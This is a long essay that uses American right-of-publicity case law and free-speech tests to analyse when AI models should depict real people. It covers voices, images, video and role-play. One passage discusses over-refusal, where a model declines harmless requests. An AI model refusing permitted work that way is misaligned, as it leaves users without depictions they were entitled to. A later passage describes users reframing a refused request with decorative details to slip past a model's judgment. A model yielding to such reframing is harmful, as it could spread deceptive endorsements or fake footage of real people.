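# How AI models should decide when to depict real people

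## The decision a model faces and the law it can borrow from

Generative AI models produce text, pictures, speech and video on request, and many requests involve real people. A user may want a poem about a footballer, a cartoon of a president, a birthday greeting in a singer's voice or a conversation with a simulated scientist. Most such depictions do no harm, and some have value as art, comment or teaching. Others deceive the public, humiliate someone, or take business from a person who earns a living from their face or voice. Companies that build these models therefore need rules about which requests a model should fulfill. American courts have spent more than a century deciding when one person may use another's identity without permission, and they have drawn many of the distinctions that such rules need.

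A user might ask a video model for a realistic clip of a sitting US senator announcing her resignation at a podium, when she has made no such announcement.

Before answering, the model has to judge what viewers would believe. Some people will believe a clip that looks like news footage, but hardly anyone will believe one in which the senator resigns to keep a lighthouse and the podium slides into the sea. The model also has to judge the clip's purpose, which could be a comedy program, a drama about an invented scandal, a lesson on misinformation or an attempt to mislead voters the night before an election. The user may not state the purpose, or may lie about it. The clip could harm the senator, and also the people she represents if they act on a false report. A caption that makes the joke clear on the user's own page may be missing when other people repost the clip. Besides making the clip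 or refusing, the model could put a label in the frame, draw the scene as a cartoon, write a script instead, or ask the user what the clip is for.

The risk of a depiction depends on its form. Text uses a person's name and facts about them, and readers generally know that somebody wrote it, though an invented quotation can still fool them. A still image can pass for a photograph. A cloned voice on the telephone leaves the listener with few other clues to the caller's identity. Video combines face and voice. In role-play, the model speaks as the person and composes the lines during the conversation, so nobody can review the whole depiction beforehand.

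All these forms use a likeness, meaning anything that identifies a particular person, such as a face, name, voice or distinctive manner. Courts have interpreted the term broadly. In *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity* (2020), the law professors Post and Rothman cite federal appeals decisions that let people sue over a singer's sound-alike, a red car that the public associated with the plaintiff, and a robot that merely brought the plaintiff to mind. Leaving the senator's name out of the prompt therefore makes little difference if viewers will recognize her anyway.

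### The right of publicity

The right of publicity is the body of law that deals most directly with such borrowing. Under US state law, it lets people stop others from using their identity without consent in certain ways. Violating it is a tort, a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue.

The law on using a person's likeness has its roots in the late nineteenth century, when portable cameras made it easy to photograph strangers and advertisers began to print the photographs. A bill in the New York legislature in 1897 would have made it a crime to publish a person's portrait without written consent, and California passed a portrait ban two years later. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, a teenager who had found her face on advertisements for flour. The ruling caused an uproar, and New York soon adopted a statute against using a living person's name or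 picture for advertising or trade without written consent. At the time, people mostly spoke of these claims in terms of privacy and hurt feelings.

The phrase "right of publicity" got its modern legal meaning from a dispute between two chewing gum companies. Haelan Laboratories had contracts giving it the exclusive use of baseball players' photographs to sell its gum, and Topps used pictures of some of the same players. Topps argued that the players had nothing to sell, because a person's only legal interest in his picture was a personal right not to have his feelings hurt. A contract like Haelan's, it said, was only the player's promise not to sue. Judge Jerome Frank (1953) rejected this argument for a majority of a federal appeals court in *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* He wrote that a person has, besides a right to privacy, a right in the publicity value of his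 photograph, and can grant it exclusively to someone else. Actors and ballplayers, he reasoned, were harmed by going unpaid for the use of their faces in advertisements, not by the exposure.

Post and Rothman stress that American law had protected the commercial side of identity well before *Haelan* in 1953, so what was new was that the right could be transferred. This matters for AI models because a company may now own the right to permit use of a person's face, and the person may no longer be free to give that permission.

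Hugo Zacchini sued a television station for broadcasting his entire act, a narrower claim than one over the use of his face. In the act, which lasted about fifteen seconds, a cannon shot him into a net some 200 feet away. In August 1972, at a county fair in Burton, Ohio, he noticed a freelance reporter with a movie camera and asked him not to film. The reporter did not film that day, but he returned the next day on his producer's instructions and recorded the whole flight. The station showed it on the eleven o'clock news with friendly commentary that urged viewers to see the act in person. Zacchini sought $25,000 in damages.

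Ohio's highest court sided with the station because the press may report matters of public interest. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to reverse. They held that the Constitution does not give the news media immunity when they broadcast a performer's entire act without his consent, just as it does not let them broadcast a copyrighted play without paying. They reasoned that people who can watch the flight at home have less reason to pay to see it, and that a state may want to encourage such acts by protecting the income from them. They added that a report that merely described the act, with or without Zacchini's picture, would have been a very different case. They awarded him no money because he still had to prove a loss, and they acknowledged that the broadcast might have brought him more spectators.

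Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting with two colleagues, doubted that "entire act" was clear enough even for this dispute, because there had probably been some fanfare before the cannon went off and the clip probably left it out. He would have started with the station's conduct and asked whether it was using the footage as ordinary news.

### A conflict with free speech

The right of publicity restricts what people may say and show, which puts it at odds with the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. Read literally, either rule would leave little of the other. Publicity law imposes liability only when a work identifies someone, so it regulates speech by content, and the Supreme Court wrote in 2015 that laws of this kind are presumptively unconstitutional. Post and Rothman think the Court overstated the point, since a literal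 reading would abolish nearly the whole right. At the opposite extreme, the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, imposes liability on anyone who appropriates another's name or likeness for his own "use or benefit", which literally covers biographers, historians and newspapers.

States have narrowed that definition in different ways. Some confine the right to commercial settings, and some require plaintiffs to show that their identity already had a market value. Some aim mainly at economic loss, while others also compensate personal injury. Nine states had a publicity or appropriation statute in 1977. By 2020, according to Post and Rothman, 25 did, and nearly all the rest recognized some version of the right through court decisions.

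Litigation grew as well. Their rough count of published decisions rose from 18 in the 1970s to 53 in the following decade, and had reached 112 by the 2010s. This is probably an undercount, because they searched one legal database for decisions whose summaries contained the phrase "right of publicity". Even so, the 2010s total is only about one decision a month for the entire country, which is little precedent for the variety of things people ask a model to make.

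Court decisions also conflict. Georgia's highest court let Martin Luther King Jr.'s representatives stop the sale of plastic busts of him, while a federal court in Alabama held that the First Amendment protected a mass-produced plaque of Rosa Parks. A New York court allowed a claim against one television docudrama, and a California court rejected a claim against another. Judges have devised several tests for which depictions are lawful, and a depiction that passes one may fail another.

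### Four interests

Post and Rothman trace the disorder to the tort itself, which prohibits an act without specifying the harm. They propose separating four interests that plaintiffs assert under this single tort. No state has divided its law this way, and they do not expect the scheme to produce answers mechanically. It still suits AI models because it starts from who is harmed and how, which a model can consider for each request without knowing which state's law applies.

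**Performance** is the interest in an act that somebody deliberately created, as Zacchini did. Suppose a user uploads a recording of a comedian's show and asks a model to extend the footage by ten minutes. Post and Rothman would let performers object when a new work derives from a recording of their actual performance, but not when it merely imitates them. On their account, a studio could violate this right by digitally reworking Tom Cruise's *Top Gun* footage into a sequel without his involvement, but not by hiring another actor to imitate him. They also cite a real case, in which the band No Doubt agreed to let a video game company scan its performances and then sued when the company used the resulting avatars beyond the terms of the contract. A generative model may have learned an actor's manner from many hours of film without reworking any one scene, and it is not obvious whether its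 output derives from those recordings or only imitates the actor.

**Commercial value** is the interest in what a person's identity can earn. A car dealer who asks for a radio spot in a retired basketball star's voice threatens it. Post and Rothman find three separate injuries here:

- *Confusion* misleads people about whether the person took part or gave an endorsement. Kareem Abdul-Jabbar sued General Motors over an Oldsmobile commercial that used his former name, chiefly because viewers would think he had agreed to it.
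- *Diminishment* wears down the value of a famous identity even when nobody is confused. The talk show host Johnny Carson won against a company called Here's Johnny Portable Toilets, though customers were unlikely to think he sponsored it.
- *Unjust enrichment* means taking for free what an advertiser would normally pay for. Ordinary people can suffer it: a court let Facebook users pursue a claim that the company had turned them into unpaid endorsers in advertisements to their friends.

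Post and Rothman stop short of saying that people fully own the commercial value of their identity. Gossip magazines, movie databases and biographers all make money from celebrities, and a full property right would put them out of business or make them ask permission.

**Control** is a person's interest in deciding how others use their identity, even when no money or insult is involved. A user might ask for a gentle illustrated story about a former classmate, under her real name. Nothing in the story is false or unkind, and the user won't sell it, but the classmate would rather not be in it. Some early judges felt strongly about this interest. When a Georgia court recognized a privacy claim in 1905, it compared a man whose face an advertiser had used to a slave under a merciless master. European data protection law draws on the same idea when it gives people control over their personal data.

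**Dignity** is the interest in not suffering degrading treatment. It is at risk when an office worker asks for a picture of a named colleague as a pig at a trough for a slide at the staff party. Post and Rothman would require a plaintiff to show that the use was "highly offensive" to a reasonable person, as most privacy torts already do. Their cases include people who objected to websites posting their arrest photographs, and professional models who found themselves in advertisements for strip clubs. One use can injure several interests at once. When a Doritos commercial imitated the voice of the singer Tom Waits, who had a strict policy against appearing in advertisements, he sued over the humiliation as well as the money.

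### Three kinds of communication

The strength of the speaker's interest also varies with the use. Courts treat a portrait in a museum differently from the same portrait on a cereal box. Post and Rothman sort uses of identity into three kinds.

*Public discourse* is the communication through which a society forms its opinions. It includes books, films, news, art, comedy and social media posts, and it extends beyond politics, since people often use celebrities to argue about public questions. The First Amendment applies to it in full. *Commercial speech* is advertising for a product or service. Courts value it mainly for the information it gives listeners, so the government may suppress it when it misleads. *Commodities* are things that courts treat as merchandise with no free speech value, such as a pencil sharpener with a film star's face on it.

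The boundaries are unclear, and commodities are the hardest to classify. A federal court held that a trading card showing Buzz Aldrin on the moon was fully protected because it conveyed information about a historic achievement. Another refused to dismiss Paris Hilton's claim over a joke birthday card. Post and Rothman suspect that the judges in Hilton's case saw the card as merchandise, whatever test they said they were applying. They also concede that no simple test can classify such items, and that a judge has to decide whether people would use the item in the kind of exchange that free speech law exists to protect.

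They combine the interests with the kinds of communication to judge which claims the Constitution allows. In the table, "fair use" means exceptions, borrowed from copyright and trademark law, that let people refer to, comment on or parody something without permission.

| Interest | In public discourse | In commercial speech | In commodities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Yes, subject to fair use | Yes, subject to fair use | Yes, subject to fair use |
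| Commercial value: confusion | Only if the confusion is explicit or serious | Yes, subject to fair use | Yes |
| Commercial value: diminishment or unjust enrichment | No | Probably, subject to fair use | Yes |
| Control | No | Perhaps, subject to fair use | Yes |
| Dignity | Generally only if the speaker deliberately misleads people about the person's participation or endorsement | Probably | Yes |

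Because the senator's resignation clip belongs to public discourse, she loses most of her possible objections, including that it cheapens her name, that its maker should have paid her, or that she would prefer to be left alone. Similarly, a candidate for office cannot use the right of publicity to block an opponent's posters or buttons with her face on them. The senator can still object to serious confusion about whether she took part, which a realistic video, unlike a pencil cartoon, is liable to cause. Defamation law may give her a separate claim if the clip harms her reputation. Thomas Kadri's *Drawing Trump Naked* (2019), which examines publicity suits that Donald Trump might bring, seeks a similar balance, with more room for expression and narrow protection for everyone against certain uses of their image.

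### Where a model differs from a court

A model that copied the courts' reasoning wholesale would go wrong, because it decides under different conditions.

Courts judge finished works. The justices in *Zacchini* knew how long the clip ran and had the announcer's script. A model has a prompt, often a sentence or two. That is little evidence when so much depends on use. In Post and Rothman's account, the status of a picture on a coffee mug depends on how people will perceive and use it, which the model cannot observe. But the work does not exist yet, so the model can still change it, for example by adding a label, which a court cannot do to a broadcast that has already aired.

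A model decides before a depiction exists, while a court can let a work circulate and order someone to pay for it. Courts do sometimes issue injunctions, and the *Haelan* judges invited the trial court to consider some quickly. The option of payment made the result in *Zacchini* easier to defend, since the performer wanted a fee and did not want to keep the film off the air. As the U.S. Supreme Court put it, in publicity cases "the only question is who gets to do the publishing". A model cannot award damages, and if it declines, the user may have no clip at all. But deciding early can prevent harm that later payment cannot undo, such as votes changed by a false resignation that spreads on the morning of an election.

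A court also hears from both sides. Frank sent the gum case back so that the trial judge could establish the date and contents of every contract. A model hears only from the user, who may say in good faith that a ballplayer has agreed to the picture and be wrong because the player has already sold the exclusive right to someone else. The player does not know about the conversation. A model should therefore give less weight to an unverified claim of consent or innocent purpose the more harm would follow if the claim were false. A claim that the colleague is in on the joke might reasonably be enough to decide in favor of the office pig, but a claim of consent or innocent purpose should count for very little with the senator's clip.

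Models also differ from courts in scale. A bad judgment binds the parties and perhaps the lower courts of one state, and the loser can appeal, whereas a model applies the same disposition to millions of requests. Powell's dissent in *Zacchini* warned that news editors unsure whether footage showed an "entire act" might decline to cover newsworthy events or use only a still picture. A developer that penalizes its model for every doubtful depiction, but never for a needless refusal, gives it the same incentive. This leads to over-refusal, where the model declines requests that would have caused no serious harm. A lax rule also repeats its errors across millions of requests, and users can reword a request until some version gets through, which litigants cannot do with a judge.

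The last difference is that the First Amendment restrains governments, while a private company may decline to produce lawful satire. Legal protection for a depiction therefore doesn't settle whether a model should make it. The classmate who would rather stay out of the story has almost no constitutional basis for a claim, but a company can still respect her wish. The company cannot exempt itself from liability, however, including under newer state laws on digital replicas. It also has users in countries where people have more control over their data than the US Constitution would probably allow. The free speech cases are still relevant to a company's choices, because if a few firms supply most of the tools for making video and all of them refuse to depict officeholders, politicians will have a protection from ridicule that no American legislature could lawfully give them.

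## The transformative use test: does the work add something of its own?

Gary Saderup had drawn celebrities in charcoal for more than 25 years when the owner of the Three Stooges' publicity rights sued him. He had sold prints and T-shirts with his drawing of the slapstick comedians, who were dead by then, and earned $75,000 from them without asking permission. A California statute lets heirs, and companies that acquire the rights, control merchandise with a dead celebrity's likeness. Saderup argued that his drawing was art and that the First Amendment protected it.

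The California Supreme Court created the transformative use test in *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001). The test protects a depiction that adds enough creative content to be more than a likeness of the person. The judges agreed that Saderup's drawing was speech. They also rejected the lower courts' view that copies made for sale have no protection, because a printed book has no less protection than its manuscript. But they unanimously ruled against Saderup.

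A judge applying the test asks whether the likeness is one of the "raw materials" of an original work or "the very sum and substance" of it. The artist wins if the work has become mainly the artist's own expression of something other than the likeness. Saderup failed that condition. He pointed out that every portrait involves creative choices. The judges accepted this and called his skill undeniable, but they thought he had used it to make a conventional portrait that sold on the Stooges' fame. They added that if they protected his drawing, they could not see what would remain of the right of publicity except claims over false endorsements.

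Judges are supposed to ask whether literal or creative elements make up more of the work, not how good the art is, so a crude cartoon can qualify even when a skillful likeness does not. Many kinds of addition count, including factual reporting, fiction, lampoon and subtle social criticism. The judges gave Andy Warhol's silkscreens of Marilyn Monroe and Elvis Presley as an example. In their view, Warhol distorted the celebrity images and changed their context until they became an ironic comment on celebrity.

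In close cases, a judge can also ask whether the work's market appeal and economic value come mainly from the fame of the person it depicts. If they come mainly from the artist's creativity, skill and reputation instead, the judge may presume that the work is transformative. If they come mainly from the person's fame, the artist can still win by pointing to creative additions.

### What the judges took from copyright

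The word "transformative" comes from copyright's fair use doctrine. American judges weigh four factors in a fair use case: the purpose and character of the new use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the original's market. *Comedy III* borrowed only part of the first factor. That part, as the U.S. Supreme Court described it in 1994, is whether a new work merely replaces the original or adds "new expression, meaning, or message".

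The California judges left out the nature of the original and the amount taken because those factors suit cases where someone copies part of a fixed work, such as a chapter of a novel, and are of little use for a face. They left out market effect because it is hard to measure for a celebrity's image and because the reasoning can become circular, since anyone who makes money from a likeness has found a market that the celebrity could claim. They also thought it unnecessary because a work that transforms a celebrity's likeness seldom takes the celebrity's customers. A fan who wants a picture of a star, for example, will not accept a grotesque parody instead.

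This reasoning assumes that the injury is lost sales. The test was designed to protect commercial value, one of the four interests that Post and Rothman distinguish. It was not designed to determine whether a depiction humiliates someone or fools its audience.

The judges also did not decide how to treat a fan who makes tribute T-shirts of a dead rock musician without seeking a profit. They raised the question because copyright's first fair use factor includes whether a use is commercial, but left it open because Saderup had sold his work. *Comedy III* therefore gives no clear answer for the many people who ask an AI model for a picture and never sell it.

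### Half-worm brothers and a golf print

Two years later the same court had a much easier case. DC Comics had published a series about a gunslinger called Jonah Hex, with a plot involving giant worms and singing cowboys. Its villains included Johnny and Edgar Autumn, half-human sons of a worm creature, with pale faces and long white hair. The musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter, who have albino features and long white hair, recognized themselves and sued, complaining that the comics portrayed them as depraved, stupid and fit to be killed.

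In *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003), the California Supreme Court unanimously sided with the publisher against the Winter brothers, both musicians. It reasoned that the brothers were raw material for cartoon characters in a larger story, and that fans who wanted pictures of the musicians would not be satisfied with the comics. A lower court had thought it mattered whether the comics were truly a parody of the brothers and whether DC had used their names to raise sales. The Supreme Court held that neither point affected whether the comics were transformative, though it left open a separate claim about the advertising. It added that judges can often decide such cases just by looking at the work and, if necessary, comparing it with a real picture of the person.

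The outcome seems right for satire, but the same distortions that insulted the Winters won DC the case. A model using only this test would have no reason to treat a named schoolteacher drawn as a worm differently from a rock star drawn as one.

A painting of the golfer Tiger Woods was a harder case because it showed him as he was. Rick Rush painted Woods's victory at the 1997 Masters Tournament, with three views of Woods in the foreground, one finishing a swing and two crouching over putts. Two caddies stand beside him with the clubhouse behind, and six famous golfers of the past look down from a blue sky. Rush's publisher issued 250 large prints at $700 and 5,000 small ones at $100, and Woods's licensing company sued.

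In *ETW Corp. v. Jireh Publishing, Inc.* (2003), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled two to one for the publisher. The majority combined several tests, including California's. It found that Rush had portrayed a historic event and conveyed the message that Woods would one day join the greats pictured in the sky, whereas Saderup had drawn only three faces. Judge Eric Clay dissented and would have given Woods judgment on the publicity claim without a trial.

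### The whole work or the person's identity

Rush had barely altered Woods but had placed him in a scene, and the majority counted that scene in Rush's favor. Later judges disagreed about whether such surroundings should count, and now apply the test in two versions. Under the whole-work version, a judge weighs everything creative in the work against the literal likeness. Under the identity version, an addition counts only if it changes the person depicted or what that depiction means.

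Paris Hilton's suit over a Hallmark birthday card was an early sign of the stricter reading. The card put her head on a cartoon waitress with her catchphrase, "that's hot". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine recounts in *9th Circuit Significantly Revises Its Opinion* (2010) that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, started from the two California decisions, contrasting the literal Stooges drawing with the half-worm Winters. It then compared the card with a video game whose makers had allegedly turned a 1990s singer, Kierin Kirby, into a space reporter of the 25th century. Kirby had lost her case. Hilton's card was much closer to life, because she had waited tables in an episode of her own reality show. The judges held that, even with the joke and the cartoon body, there was enough doubt to keep Hallmark from ending the case early, but they did not hold that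 the card was unlawful.

The two versions came into conflict over *NCAA Football*, a video game series by Electronic Arts that simulated American college football. The company modeled a digital player on every real one, with nearly the same height, weight, build, skin tone and hair color, and sent questionnaires to team equipment managers to learn the players' distinctive habits. It left the players' names off the jerseys, but users could upload them. The players were not paid, and two former quarterbacks, Ryan Hart of Rutgers and Samuel Keller of Arizona State and Nebraska, sued in different states.

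Hart's case reached the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey. In the Third Circuit's *Hart v. EA* (2013), a majority of two applied the identity version in steps:

1. They looked at the avatar, which matched Hart down to his accessories. Drawing him in pixels did not transform him, they reasoned, any more than charcoal had transformed the Stooges.
2. They looked at the context. The digital Hart played college football in a college stadium, as the real one had.
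3. They considered that users could edit the avatar. Small edits left a recognizable Hart, and after large ones the avatar no longer depicted Hart at all, so neither kind transformed him.

The company also pointed to the rest of the game, including its original graphics, sound and invented seasons. The Third Circuit majority refused to count creative work that did not affect Hart's identity. Otherwise, they warned, a company could use a celebrity's unaltered likeness in one part of a game and escape liability by adding something fanciful to another, larger part. They were also concerned that letting an editing feature excuse the copying would allow "cynical abuse". They did protect one use of Hart, a photograph that appeared briefly in a montage in the 2009 edition, because the montage gave the picture additional meaning.

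Judge Thomas Ambro, dissenting, admitted that Hart would win if the case turned on the public's sense of fairness. But he argued that the phrase "raw materials" makes sense only if a judge looks at the work made from them. He thought the Woods print showed the majority's mistake, since the artist had done nothing to Woods's likeness except surround it with other things. (Both opinions in *Hart* wrongly describe the print as a collage of photographs, but the argument still holds because Rush's painted Woods is also a plain likeness.) A football game in which users direct the play in matches that never took place seemed to him considerably more transformative than the print.

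Keller won ten weeks later, again by two to one, in the Ninth Circuit's *In re NCAA Student-Athlete Name & Likeness Licensing Litigation* (2013). The majority relied on a California ruling in the band No Doubt's suit over its avatars. Players could make the avatars perform in outer space or sing songs the band would have refused to sing, but the California court still considered them exact depictions of the band doing what had made it famous. Keller, too, appeared in his real role, as a quarterback on a football field. As in Hilton's case, the Ninth Circuit held only that the company could not defeat the claim at the outset.

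In dissent, Judge Sidney Thomas called for a "holistic" reading of the game and faulted the majority for concentrating on one athlete, according to the law firm Weintraub Tobin's *The Ninth Circuit Throws a Penalty Flag Against Electronic Arts* (2013). He reasoned partly that a user could turn Keller into an overweight quarterback with a weak arm, or play forever without meeting him, according to another firm's commentary, Farella Braun + Martel's *Balancing Freedom Of Expression And The Right Of Publicity*. The majority answered that the company would not have gone to such trouble to copy each player if the copies had no value, and that copying many people did not excuse it.

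Eight federal judges, including two trial judges, applied this test to the same game series. Five sided with the players and three with the company. (A California trial judge had also ruled against the company in *Davis v. Electronic Arts*, over its professional football games.) The eight judges mostly agreed about what the game contained but disagreed about how much of it to consider.

In 2014 a Los Angeles trial judge considered a different game as a whole and reached the opposite result. Manuel Noriega, the former military ruler of Panama, had sued Activision because its game *Call of Duty: Black Ops II* portrayed him as a kidnapper and murderer. The judge in *Noriega v. Activision* dismissed the suit, reasoning that Noriega was a tiny part of a complex game whose value came from the company's creativity and reputation. But Keller had also been a tiny part of his game. One possible distinction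 is that the football company sold its game on the accuracy of its rosters, while few people bought *Black Ops II* because Noriega was in it. That distinction is about why people buy a game, though, and the test is supposed to be about what its makers added.

### Does the test punish realism?

Biographers and docudrama makers try to portray people accurately, but under the identity version, the more accurate a portrayal is, the less transformative it seems. Thomas warned that the *NCAA* ruling endangered the use of historical figures in films, books and sound recordings. Ambro added that courts had long protected realistic films and novels about real people, including commercial ones, and that the majority was protecting video games less than other works. The *Hart v. EA amici brief in support of petition for rehearing* (2013), in which outside parties asked the full Third Circuit to rehear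 Hart's case, argued that the ruling had created legal uncertainty far beyond one game.

The Ninth Circuit majority denied that their ruling reached so far. They wrote that a judge should ask whether a likely purchaser mainly wants a reproduction of the celebrity or the artist's expressive work. This only partly answers the concern, because some people watch a film about a dead singer mainly to see the singer recreated, and it would be odd if their motives made the film unlawful.

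In 2017 the television network FX broadcast *Feud*, a miniseries about the rivalry between Bette Davis and Joan Crawford, with Catherine Zeta-Jones as the actress Olivia de Havilland. De Havilland, then 100, had not given permission, and she sued. As the critics had predicted, a trial judge let her publicity claim go ahead, reasoning that FX had tried to make her appear as real as possible and so had transformed nothing.

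A California appeals court reversed the decision in *De Havilland v. FX Networks* (2018). The judges held that no one, famous or unknown, owns history or can veto a dramatist's portrayal of them. They thought the First Amendment protected the series even if it was not transformative, but they found that it was. De Havilland's character was on screen for less than 17 of the series' 392 minutes and was one part of a story about Hollywood's treatment of women.

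The decision is a good answer to the fear that California's test will suppress docudrama, but a weaker defense of the test itself, because the judges relied first on a broader principle of free speech and then applied the whole-work version of the test. The screen-time figure would not help a film in which the subject appears in every scene. Its makers would have to rely on its script, structure and invented dialogue, and the original *Comedy III* opinion supports them, since it lists both factual reporting and fictionalized portrayal as transformative. The maker of a portrait with no story would have much less to rely on.

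The two versions of the test give the same results in extreme cases but different results for realistic depictions of people in elaborate settings. The entries in the identity column for the last two rows are inferences, because the judges in those cases did not apply that version.

| Work | Whole-work version | Identity version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Stooges shirts | Fails | Fails | Artist lost |
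| Half-worm brothers | Passes | Passes | Publisher won |
| Tiger Woods print | Passes | Disputed between the judges in *Hart* | Publisher won |
| *NCAA Football* | Passes, according to the dissenters | Fails | Players' claims went ahead |
| Noriega in *Call of Duty* | Passes | Doubtful | Game company won |
| De Havilland in *Feud* | Passes | Doubtful | Network won |

### The Supreme Court narrows the copyright version

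In 2023, in a case about Warhol's work, the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the copyright idea of transformative use, which California had borrowed. Lynn Goldsmith had photographed the musician Prince in 1981, and Warhol later based a series of silkscreens and drawings on the photograph. When Prince died in 2016, a magazine publisher paid Warhol's foundation to put one of them on a commemorative cover. Goldsmith received no payment or credit.

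In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, seven of the nine justices held that the first fair use factor favored the photographer, Lynn Goldsmith. Her photograph and the foundation's picture served essentially the same purpose, illustrating magazine stories about Prince, and the foundation's use was commercial. New meaning or expression still matters after the ruling, but it is not enough by itself when the new work serves the same purpose as the original. The justices ruled only on the foundation's licensing of the picture to a magazine and expressed no view on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the series it came from. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with Chief Justice John Roberts, objected that the majority had disregarded how much Warhol changed the photograph.

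The decision interprets the federal Copyright Act, so state courts don't have to change their publicity tests, and it is unsettled whether they will do so voluntarily. A celebrity's lawyer can argue that the central question in *Comedy III* came from copyright law, so the test should change when copyright law does. The defense can reply that the California judges declined to adopt all of fair use and deliberately left out market effect, which comparing purposes partly brings back.

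If courts did carry it over, satire would be fairly safe, because a mocking picture seldom serves the same purpose as an ordinary portrait. Decorative portraits would be at more risk, because a high-contrast picture of a singer may add plenty of style and still serve the same purpose as any other poster of the singer. Even the Warhol silkscreens that the California Supreme Court cited as a model would need a new argument when someone sold them simply as pictures of Marilyn Monroe.

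### Generated pictures

Suppose a user asks an image model for a picture of a well-known tennis champion. A picture of her as a heron in a lace ruff, returning serve with a fish, passes either version of the test for the same reasons the half-worm brothers did. A photorealistic picture of her serving in a packed stadium fails both versions because, as in Keller's case, it shows her looking like herself and doing what made her famous.

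Style alone is not enough to pass the test. Saderup's drawing was in charcoal, and the Third Circuit held that recreating someone in a new medium does not satisfy the test "without more". A watercolor of the same serve is therefore doubtful, although people would be much less likely to take it for a photograph. A photorealistic picture of her serving on the moon might pass under the whole-work version but would probably fail under the identity version, as No Doubt's concert in space did.

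The secondary question does little to help generated pictures. The judges in *Comedy III* were thinking of buyers who valued an artist's skill and reputation. An anonymous user who types one sentence has no reputation to attract buyers, so most of the picture's appeal will usually come from the champion it shows.

Writing passes the test more easily than sound, since a poem about the champion consists almost entirely of new words. A song in a cloned voice may add nothing except the imitation. In a 1981 ruling against an Elvis Presley impersonator, a federal court in New Jersey held that a mere copy, however skillful, has no creative component, and the California judges cited that ruling with approval. Role-play can pass or fail. A simulated comedian who repeats his own routines resembles the impersonator, while one who becomes a detective in the user's story is closer to raw material for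 a new work.

This test is attractive for a model because the model can apply it to the output. It can compare a draft picture with what it knows of the person's appearance and career, much as the judges in *Winter* thought they could decide by viewing the comics. It does not need to know whether the person consented, what the user intends or who will see the result, which are the facts it is least able to check.

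Much of the harm also depends on these facts. An accurate picture of the senator at a podium adds nothing, but a realistic clip of her announcing a resignation that never happened contains an invented event and invented dialogue, which a judge could treat as creative additions. In an earlier case, the actor Dustin Hoffman sued a magazine that used a computer to put his head, from a still of the film *Tootsie*, on another man's body in a different dress. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that it would have found the image transformative, partly because Hoffman himself complained that it was a false portrayal. In 2013 the court noted that this was a brief aside. The reasoning made sense for a playful fashion feature, but applied mechanically to deceptive video, it would give a forger more protection for inventing more.

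Users can also add decoration deliberately to pass the test. Someone whose request for a realistic clip of a singer praising a diet pill has failed might ask again with a neon skyline, a tame leopard and a title card. This is reframing, which means changing the stated purpose or surface details of a request while the harmful part of the output stays the same. The whole-work version is especially vulnerable to reframing because it counts every added detail as a creative contribution. The identity version is more resistant, since the skyline and the leopard don't change how the singer is depicted, but users can still satisfy it by giving her an invented role in which she recommends the pill just as convincingly.

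Even substantial additions may not stop people from believing that the person depicted was involved in a work or approved it. In a survey that Woods's company submitted, and that Clay cited in his *ETW* dissent, 62 percent of respondents thought Woods was connected with the print or had approved it, and only 11 percent thought he was not connected with it. The clubhouse and the six golfers in the sky helped the publisher win the case, but buyers could not tell from them that Woods had no part in the print. A user can also crop the leopard out of the diet-pill clip before posting it, leaving the singer's endorsement.

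## The relatedness and Rogers tests: is the person relevant, and is anyone misled?

Ginger Rogers, like Tiger Woods, offered a survey as evidence that people wrongly connected her with someone else's work, in her case Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred* (1986). The film is about two fictional Italian cabaret dancers who once made a living imitating Rogers and Fred Astaire. They reunite on a television show years after retiring, and Fellini uses the reunion to satirize modern television. Rogers sued the film's producers and distributors, arguing that the title exploited her name and made people think that she had approved the film or that it was about her.

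Rogers's survey covered 201 people who expected to see a movie in the next six months. Thirty-eight percent thought she had something to do with the film, and about 14 percent thought she had helped to make it. Even the distributor's publicists began collecting old photographs of Rogers and Astaire for a possible advertising campaign when they first heard the title. The trial judge dismissed her suit anyway, reasoning that trademark law does not apply to a title that is artistic expression.

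In *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, agreed that Rogers should lose but thought the trial judge's rule went too far. The judges wrote that someone who buys a book, like someone who buys a can of peas, has a right not to be misled about its source. They also rejected Rogers's proposal, under which Fellini could have used her name only if he had no other way to say what his film was about, because they thought banning particular words risks suppressing ideas. They adopted two tests, one for each of her main claims.

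### Two tests from one case

The relatedness test governs publicity claims. It protects the use of a person's identity unless the use is:

- wholly unrelated to the work, or
- simply a disguised advertisement for goods or services.

The Rogers test governs trademark claims, including claims of false endorsement, in which a person says that someone falsely suggested their approval. It protects the use of a name in an artistic work unless the use:

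- has no artistic relevance to the work at all, or
- has some relevance but explicitly misleads people about the work's source or content.

Lawyers often call both tests "the Rogers test", but the relatedness test has no condition about misleading people, so a work can pass it and still deceive everyone who sees it. A person who brings a publicity claim also doesn't have to show that anyone was confused.

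The relatedness test also has a weaker legal basis. Rogers lived in Oregon, whose courts had not yet decided the scope of the right of publicity, so the judges had to predict how New York courts would expect Oregon courts to rule. They drew on a New York ruling and on a California judge's opinion about a film on the silent-movie star Rudolph Valentino. The California judge had suggested that Valentino's heirs might have a claim against a "Rudolph Valentino's Cookbook" whose recipes had nothing to do with him. *Deepfakes and Dog Toys*, by the law professor Michael Murray (2024), counts seven federal appeals courts that have adopted the trademark test. Courts in only five states have cited the *Rogers* decision, and none of those states has made it the sole test of free expression.

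The trademark test depends heavily on the word "explicitly". The judges gave examples of titles that might fail, such as one that falsely included the phrase "an authorized biography", or "The True Life Story of Ginger and Fred" on a film about two invented dancers. They thought the hit song "Bette Davis Eyes" was safe, even if a few people might suppose that Davis had approved it. Fellini's title passed because his characters go by those nicknames and it contained no statement that Rogers took part. The judges accepted that some people would misunderstand the title, but considered that risk less serious than restricting Fellini's expression.

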